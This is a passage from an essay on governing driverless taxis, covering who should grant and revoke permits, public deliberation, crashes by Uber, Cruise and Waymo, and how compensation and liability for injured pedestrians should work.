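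The state can withdraw permission it has granted. In November the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban covered only the roads that worried the department and did not affect the rest of Waymo's service. A company that loses a permit can demand a hearing from the department, but the rules give no equivalent right to a resident who thinks the department should have acted sooner.

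People can also sue over the rules, as the Teamsters union did in August 2026 when it asked a court to repeal California's rules for driverless trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first truck-testing permits days after the union sued, so a lawsuit doesn't stop permits unless a court orders the state to stop issuing them.

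The county-by-county votes that a San Francisco supervisor called for after KitKat's death would give residents a direct say that they now lack, and polls in the city suggest that voters might well approve the cars. But a yes-or-no ballot leaves out conditions that many people want, such as keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours. Changing a measure that California voters have passed also usually takes another vote, so the county would have to keep its decision until the next ballot even if the software got much better or worse the following year.

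A better procedure would let voters decide whether their county may set conditions on driverless cars, and let elected supervisors set those conditions and revise them as data came in. Even then, car users could outvote cyclists, so the state would still need to protect people whose risk rises.

#### New York

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an exception to New York's driver's-seat rule to allow limited driverless services outside New York City. She dropped the plan in February because the legislature didn't support it. Taxi drivers had campaigned against such services.

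Elected politicians who answer to the people on the roads made this decision, which is something California's cities cannot offer. But the legislature refused the plan without a vote, so it gave no official reasons, and nobody can check whether it considered the people robotaxis might have saved. A company or a blind traveller also had no ruling to appeal.

#### Britain and Germany

Britain gives local government more power than California does. Before ministers grant a permit for a driverless taxi service, they must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities it is likely to affect noticeably, and the local licensing authority must consent. In London that authority is Transport for London, which the mayor chairs, so an elected politician can block a service there. Permits last at most five years, and holders must publish reports on how they serve older and disabled passengers.

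These rules do less for individual residents. A resident who objected could ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether ministers followed the law, but not whether they chose wisely.

Under a law Germany passed in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in each state approves the area where it may run, after consulting the municipalities. A town can therefore raise concerns about a dangerous junction without having to judge the software. According to TransportXtra's *City dwellers are ambivalent about robotaxis*, Hamburg is testing shared rides and plans a large-scale driverless service, and mayors across Europe are under pressure to decide quickly.

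### Which level should decide

Robotaxis run on local streets, but many of their benefits go to people who live elsewhere. A suburb on the road to an airport could ban the cars and lose little, while travellers from across the region would lose a safer ride. Its council has no reason to count the deaths that the ban causes elsewhere, since the victims don't vote there. The San Francisco Bay Area has 101 cities and towns, and if each set its own braking rules, a company would probably serve only a few of them. Small cities also can't afford engineers to examine driving software.

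A distant government can make the opposite mistake. A state commission might correctly find that a service helps the region but overlook the one neighbourhood where empty cars queue outside a depot all night. It is also less likely than a local government to know which alley fire engines always use to leave a station, or how crowds cross the tracks at a trolley stop.

The level of government that decides should depend on the question. How well a car must detect pedestrians is the same problem in every town, so a national regulator can study it once. Cities should have a say over pick-up points, school streets, emergency routes and perhaps fleet size, because they know these places and have to deal with the results. If a city sets a condition that affects neighbouring towns, it should have to give its reasons to a state body that can overturn the condition. Otherwise a council could ban robotaxis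 in effect, without openly doing so, by closing every useful street to them.

This division would still leave some disputes. A city might want robotaxis to drive at 20 miles per hour near cyclists, and that rule would concern both the street and the software. The state could require every company to support a short list of settings and let each city choose among them. Companies would then have to program each setting only once.

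### Asking the public to deliberate

Hearings mostly attract people who already have a strong view. A public deliberation brings in a more ordinary mix of people and gives them time to learn about the subject. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) describes one that the British government commissioned in 2018 on driverless and connected vehicles. Organisers recruited people in five places, including Glasgow and the Welsh town of Abergavenny, and described the topic only as "the future of transport" so that they wouldn't attract mainly enthusiasts.

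Each group met for three workshops between October and December, lasting an evening, a full day and a half-day, and 158 people completed at least two. They questioned engineers, academics and officials. In three of the places, some also tried a simulator, a slow driverless pod or a highly automated car. In the second workshop, everyone chose the five that mattered most to them from a list of 33 concerns, such as road safety or affordability, and used those five to judge three imagined futures. In the third workshop, groups wrote principles for introducing the cars.

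Most participants were fairly positive, but only on conditions:

- The cars must be proven safe and secure.
- Everyone must be able to benefit.
- The cars must be good for society and for jobs.
- People must keep control over how they travel.
- It must be clear who is accountable when something goes wrong.
- New bodies should oversee the cars.

Most participants did not think it was enough for the cars to be safer on average. Many believed that automation was coming whatever the public thought, but still wanted to influence how it was introduced. The organisers had expected opinions to differ by age and driving habits. They found few clear patterns, though the sample was too small to rule out such differences.

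In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), who both worked on the 2018 dialogue, criticise what governments usually want from such exercises. They describe a common assumption that people who learn about a technology will accept and then adopt it. This treats the public as future users instead of citizens, and the technology as if its form were already settled. Some developers seem to share the assumption. One quoted in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* talked about "educating the public".

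The 2018 dialogue partly fits this description. In the report's foreword, the head of the government's driverless vehicle centre wrote that the technology's full benefits depended on building public trust. The organisers also dropped a planned question about the role of government to make time for one about sharing vehicles. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), an independent evaluation, found that the dialogue had affected officials' case for funding and how they talked about the cars, and it called for closer links to policymaking. The UK government's later *Great self driving exploration* still describes public acceptability as vital to the government's goals.

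On the other hand, the participants asked for new regulators and protection for workers, which they would hardly have done if the organisers had merely led them towards acceptance. Stilgoe, in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, says that his team treated participants as citizens, and that deliberation should be neither an endorsement nor a veto. That seems right, since nobody elected these 158 people. But if deliberation can't bind a government, it needs another way to influence decisions. A government could promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing and explain any it rejects.

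The British workshops of 2026 show how the organisers' materials can affect the result. Researchers met separately with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and around the Norfolk village of Acle, and surveyed them before and after. The share of participants who thought a "careful and competent" driver was a reasonable standard for judging driverless cars rose from 38 to 73 percent.

Workshop participants had seen a graph that placed the "careful and competent" driver well above the average driver. The Department for Transport acknowledges that this comparison may have won more support than the phrase alone would have. The Automated Vehicles Act doesn't say how far above average a careful and competent driver is. A minister who cites the 73 percent support should therefore hold companies to the higher standard that those supporters thought they were approving.

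## Answering for a death

Participants in Britain's 2018 public dialogue wanted it to be clear who would be accountable when something went wrong. A city should settle this before it grants a permit, because the answer affects whether the permit is fair. A cyclist has more reason to accept a small risk from robotaxis if she knows what will happen after a crash. An independent body should investigate, the company should tell the truth and fix the fault, the regulator should be able to stop the cars in the meantime, and somebody should pay for the cyclist's care. Without these arrangements, she would bear the whole loss as well as the risk.

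### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car driven by software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the employee had been looking at a phone and that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent false alarms.

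The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It said that Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing there while impaired also contributed. By contrast, Tempe's police chief had told a newspaper the day after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault.

Uber stopped testing at once, cooperated with investigators and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, then sold the programme in December 2020. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

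In spring 2018, the American motoring association AAA found that 73 percent of drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 percent a few months earlier. A fatal crash that March involving Tesla's driver assistance may have contributed to the increase.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet, as Understanding AI describes. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, and the software had wrongly classified this one as a side impact. The woman survived with serious injuries.

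Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it a video ending when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but, although they knew about the dragging, had not mentioned it aloud.

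The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, recalled 950 of them and lost its chief executive. It paid the woman roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

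Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. All of the penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or left out, not for dragging the woman.

Uber's programme lasted nearly three years after its car killed somebody, while Cruise's lasted only 14 months after a crash that killed nobody. That suggests concealment did more damage to Cruise than the injury. The comparison is rough, though, because regulators learned about the dragging, the worst of the harm, from the same video that exposed Cruise's misleading account. California had also already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet that August after a collision with a fire engine, and General Motors blamed cost and competition when it pulled out. The dragging alone would probably have led to a suspension, but the concealment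 made the permits much harder to win back because the department had little reason to believe what the company told it next.

A regulator is right to treat concealment as a separate and very serious failure, because it can't order a fix for a dangerous fault it doesn't know about. A company that hides one woman's injury leaves many other people near its cars exposed to the same danger until the fault is corrected.

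### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that a media report prompted the agency's investigation. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car set off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

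Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. A software recall like this doesn't have to take any cars off the road, because the company can send the new software over the air.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but then passed it because the remote worker gave the car a wrong answer, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Two days later, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The same federal investigation also covers an incident with another bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

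In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had counted came after a software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total count is hidden and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. If the incidents cover one school year, about three months of it came before the fix and six after, so most incidents would still fall in the later period unless the monthly rate dropped by at least half. The fleet was also growing, which would tend to raise the number of incidents. But a recall is meant to remove a defect, and children were still encountering this one months later.

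According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that no incident had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. But other drivers' carelessness doesn't justify sending out cars with a known fault.

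No regulator suspended the service, even for part of the day. The school district had asked Waymo not to run its cars while children were boarding, but they were still running at that time when the January incident happened at 7:55 a.m. Suspending the service for two hours each morning and afternoon on 180 school days would have kept the cars off the road for 720 hours, or about 8 percent of the year.

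A regulator can also let existing cars run but stop a company from adding more. China did this after Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan in April 2026. Smy reports in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* that it suspended Apollo Go, issued no new licences and barred other operators from expanding until it had analysed the failure. The freeze was hard on companies that had done nothing wrong, but nobody yet knew whether they had the same weakness. When the fault is in one company's software, as with Waymo's cars and school buses, a regulator would need to freeze only that company's fleet.

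Measures like these matter because investigations are slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began, between January 2027 and January 2028. By then Waymo may have 20,000 cars. IIHS also warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Meanwhile, Waymo recalled its cars again in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

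### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was leaving an elementary school in Santa Monica after dropping off a passenger. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries.

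Waymo told NHTSA the same day and soon published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

The comparison also leaves out how fast the car should have been going. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says investigators will examine whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The speed limit where it hit the child was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

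A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that a car travelling at less than about 16 miles per hour would have stopped before it reached her, with the same braking over the same distance. The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the square of its speed. The car braked from 17 miles per hour to about 6, and the square root of 17² − 6², or 253, is about 16. The software may well have braked better than a person could, but a more careful driver going 15 might not have hit her.

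Critics and labour leaders called for the service to stop, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Federal agencies opened investigations but didn't restrict the cars, and California approved Waymo's large expansion seven months later. It probably helped Waymo that it reported the crash promptly and that the girl could walk away.

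### Whether a driverless car has killed anyone

By December 2026, no public investigation had attributed a death to a car driving itself with nobody at the wheel. Uber's car in Tempe had an employee in the driver's seat, so Shaban describes the January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a driverless car. In that crash and in the September 2025 death of a motorcyclist in Tempe, other vehicles seem to have caused the fatal injuries.

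The Dallas crash of August 2026 began much as the Cruise crash did. An empty Waymo was travelling at 24 miles per hour when it detected a man stepping into the road about 150 feet ahead and began to slow. An SUV doing 35 in a 30 mile-per-hour zone then hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the side of the Waymo, which by then was moving at about 5 miles per hour. Alvarez reports that the Waymo stopped immediately, that the company shared its speed and detection data with the police and the public, and that the police said nobody was at fault. These are early accounts, partly from the company. Reyes (2026) warns in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* that they are not a final decision about fault. The police chief's first impression of the Uber crash is a good reason to wait for one.

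Some other cases are less clear. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied causing the delay. In December 2025, a robotaxi from the Chinese company Hello hit two people near a crossing in Zhuzhou and trapped one of them underneath. According to the AI Incident Database's *Baidu Apollo RT6*, the authorities suspended the service and police commissioned technical tests. The entry says both victims went to hospital but doesn't mention a death. China publishes no crash data, so there could be deaths that outsiders don't know about.

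These cases only partly support Mawakana's forecast that society will accept a death. Herzberg's death is the closest thing to a test. The industry survived it, and Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, less than nine months later. But Arizona suspended Uber, and many people became more afraid of the technology. Waymo's three fatal crashes have mostly not troubled the public, but it had no clear reason to blame the car in any of them.

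A death probably won't end driverless cars as a whole, but it may end the company responsible, especially if the company hides something. Nobody knows how people would react if a robotaxi with a record of failing to stop for school buses killed a child getting off a bus.

### Why compensation may be a condition of fair risk

If a robotaxi breaks a pedestrian's back and nobody compensates her, she alone bears a loss from an activity that gives riders transport and earns the company fares. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai argued in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2021) that whoever imposes a risk must guarantee its victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable degree. Endörfer derives this duty from Cai's principle that people may reject a needlessly high risk. Precautions make harm less likely and compensation makes it less bad, so a company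 that can afford both should provide them.

Endörfer agrees with the requirement, but argues that ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, can't support it. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people who live under flight paths each face a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully compensate for it. The airlines could either pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt or pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more.

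Beforehand, both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raised the payment to a dollar, the second scheme would give everyone better prospects. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has lost his arm, that the dollar had settled the matter.

Endörfer considers several ways out:

- People might have a duty to help Jeb anyway. If that duty is as generous as full compensation, it would also satisfy ex post contractualists, who judge by what finally happens to each person, so the ex ante view would no longer have the advantage of permitting more. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be.
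- Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation relieves people's fear. Endörfer replies that such small risks cause little fear, and that the airlines could cover it with a slightly larger payment in advance.
- People are risk-averse, so they might insist on being insured. Endörfer thinks that for enough money, perhaps $10,000, they would rationally give the insurance up. This might cost far more in total, but contractualists can't add up small costs to many different payers.

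The reply about risk aversion is weaker for robotaxis. Suppose the cars in a city of a million people seriously injure ten residents a year, each of whom needs $2 million, and 600,000 riders cover the cost through their fares. Compensating the injured would cost each rider about $33 a year. Paying every resident $10,000 would cost each rider nearly $17,000, which any rider could reasonably reject. A smaller payment would cost riders less but persuade fewer residents to go without insurance. An ex ante contractualist could therefore often support compensation after a crash. Endörfer still seems right that this is an odd reason to compensate the injured woman, who would get her money only because insurance happens to be the cheaper scheme.

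Ex post contractualism gives a more natural reason to compensate the woman. On this view, her injury counts in full and outweighs each rider's convenience unless compensation makes up for most of the harm to her. Paying her is therefore part of what makes the service permissible.

Under both versions, paying compensation doesn't make it permissible for a company to be reckless. Endörfer gives the example of a man who fires a gun with bullets in five of its six chambers at people's legs and pays anyone he hits. Likewise, a company that leaves a known fault in its cars can't justify doing so by paying the families of those killed.

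No payment can make up for a death, so an ex post contractualist can justify a practice that kills people only by the deaths it prevents. Endörfer would exempt ambulances from ordinary traffic rules if this saves more people than it kills, but not to deliver cold medicine. If a city can justify a robotaxi death at all, it must do so by the deaths that robotaxis prevent. The money owed to the family is for what they themselves have lost.

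### If the pedestrian can't prove a defect

Suppose a robotaxi fails to slow for a woman crossing at dusk and breaks her pelvis. The software learned to drive from data, and even the company's engineers can't say exactly why it didn't brake. Whether she gets any money depends on the kind of law she can use.

| | What she has to show | If nobody can explain the software |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | She may lose, unless the court compares the car with a careful driver |
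| Product liability | The car or its software was defective, often by pointing to a safer design | She may lose, unless the court infers a defect from the crash itself |
| No-fault | The car injured her | The insurer or fund still pays |

**Negligence** works well against human drivers because jurors know what careful driving looks like. Against a company, the woman might have to show that its engineers tested the software carelessly, which she is in no position to know. Widen and Koopman have proposed a simpler rule, under which the company would be liable if a human driver would have been negligent to drive as the car did. According to Reyes, Texas traffic law treats the software as the vehicle's operator, but this alone doesn't decide who pays after a crash.

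Under **product liability**, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she may need expensive experts and access to the company's records. Reyes Law notes that even a recall for a similar fault doesn't automatically establish liability. If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child, lawyers could also have argued about whether the software or the remote worker was at fault.

Under Texas's ordinary rules, someone who is more than half responsible for her own injury recovers no damages. A pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk could therefore lose her case even if a careful driver would have seen her in time.

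**No-fault schemes** avoid most of these disputes. New Zealand has a public fund that covers nearly all accidental injuries, and in exchange people mostly give up the right to sue. Under a narrower British law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim still has to show that the car caused the injury, and the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. But the victim doesn't have to find the defect, and the insurer has the money and expertise to look for it.

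This seems the fairest arrangement for people who never agreed to the risk. It also fits Fletcher's view that someone who imposes a nonreciprocal risk should pay for the injuries it causes, whether or not they were careless.

The main worries about no-fault schemes are cost and weaker incentives for safety. The cost would probably be modest. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fund that paid an average of $100,000 per crash, whoever caused it, would need about 7 cents a mile, or 13 cents for each mile with a passenger. Claims based on fault are much rarer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million Waymo miles. At the current crash rate, that distance would produce about 17 injury crashes. Crashes that other people caused probably account for most of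 the difference.

The incentive problem is harder, because if every company pays the same rate per mile, a dangerous one pays no more than a safe one. Insurers normally charge more to customers with bad records, but Jang shows that robotaxi records contain little data and that each software release can change the risk. In his model, an insurer would give a city's own record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46 and rely on the pooled average and other information for the rest. With a weight of 0.3, a city with double the average crash rate would be rated only about a quarter worse than average, since the model averages rates on a logarithmic scale. For now, premiums would only weakly punish a bad record, so a regulator would still need the power to fine companies and suspend permits. Letting victims sue for more when they can show that a company ignored a fault it knew about would also help.

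### What money can't settle

Damages can undervalue a death even when a court finds the company liable. Under Texas law, a wrongful death claim is for the benefit of the victim's spouse, children and parents. A separate claim lets the heirs and the estate recover what the victim could have sued for. If a robotaxi instantly killed a woman with no such relatives, nobody could bring the first claim, and the second might be worth little because she hadn't lived long enough to suffer or run up medical bills. The company could owe far less than if it had injured her badly. Her life was worth no less than that of somebody with children, so a city shouldn't rely on lawsuits alone to make companies careful.

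Many people also want somebody to blame. When a human driver kills a pedestrian, the victim's family can direct their anger at a person who might feel guilty, apologise or go to prison. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people look for someone to punish for a harm that a robot caused and find nobody who deserves it. Punishing the software makes no sense, and a company can't feel remorse, even in Texas, where a driverless car's traffic tickets go to its owner or the company authorised to run it.

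An empty driver's seat may at least prevent an employee in the car from being unfairly blamed for a crash. After Herzberg's death, the employee in the car was the only person convicted, although the NTSB found serious failures in how Uber had designed its software and supervised its staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. But the remote worker in Michigan who answered "No" could have been blamed in the same way if a child had been crossing. A School Bus Fleet article reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use such workers. Investigators should ask what the worker could see, how long they had to answer and why the car relied on a single reply.

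Someone is often to blame even when nobody is driving. An executive who learns that the cars don't recognise wheelchairs and sends them out anyway has made an ordinary, blameworthy choice. So has a manager who leaves out of a crash report that the car dragged someone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information, with a more serious offence if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Such conduct seems a better target for criminal law than the crash itself, because the law then punishes a decision that someone made.

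Sometimes nobody will be to blame. A company might test carefully, report honestly and still kill a pedestrian through a fault that no reasonable engineer would have found. The pedestrian's family would still deserve to hear what the car detected, what it did and what the company has changed since, preferably from somebody senior and in person. Companies often settle such cases confidentially, and a grieving family may have good reasons to accept. The regulator should still get the full account and publish what it can, because other pedestrians also have an interest in it.
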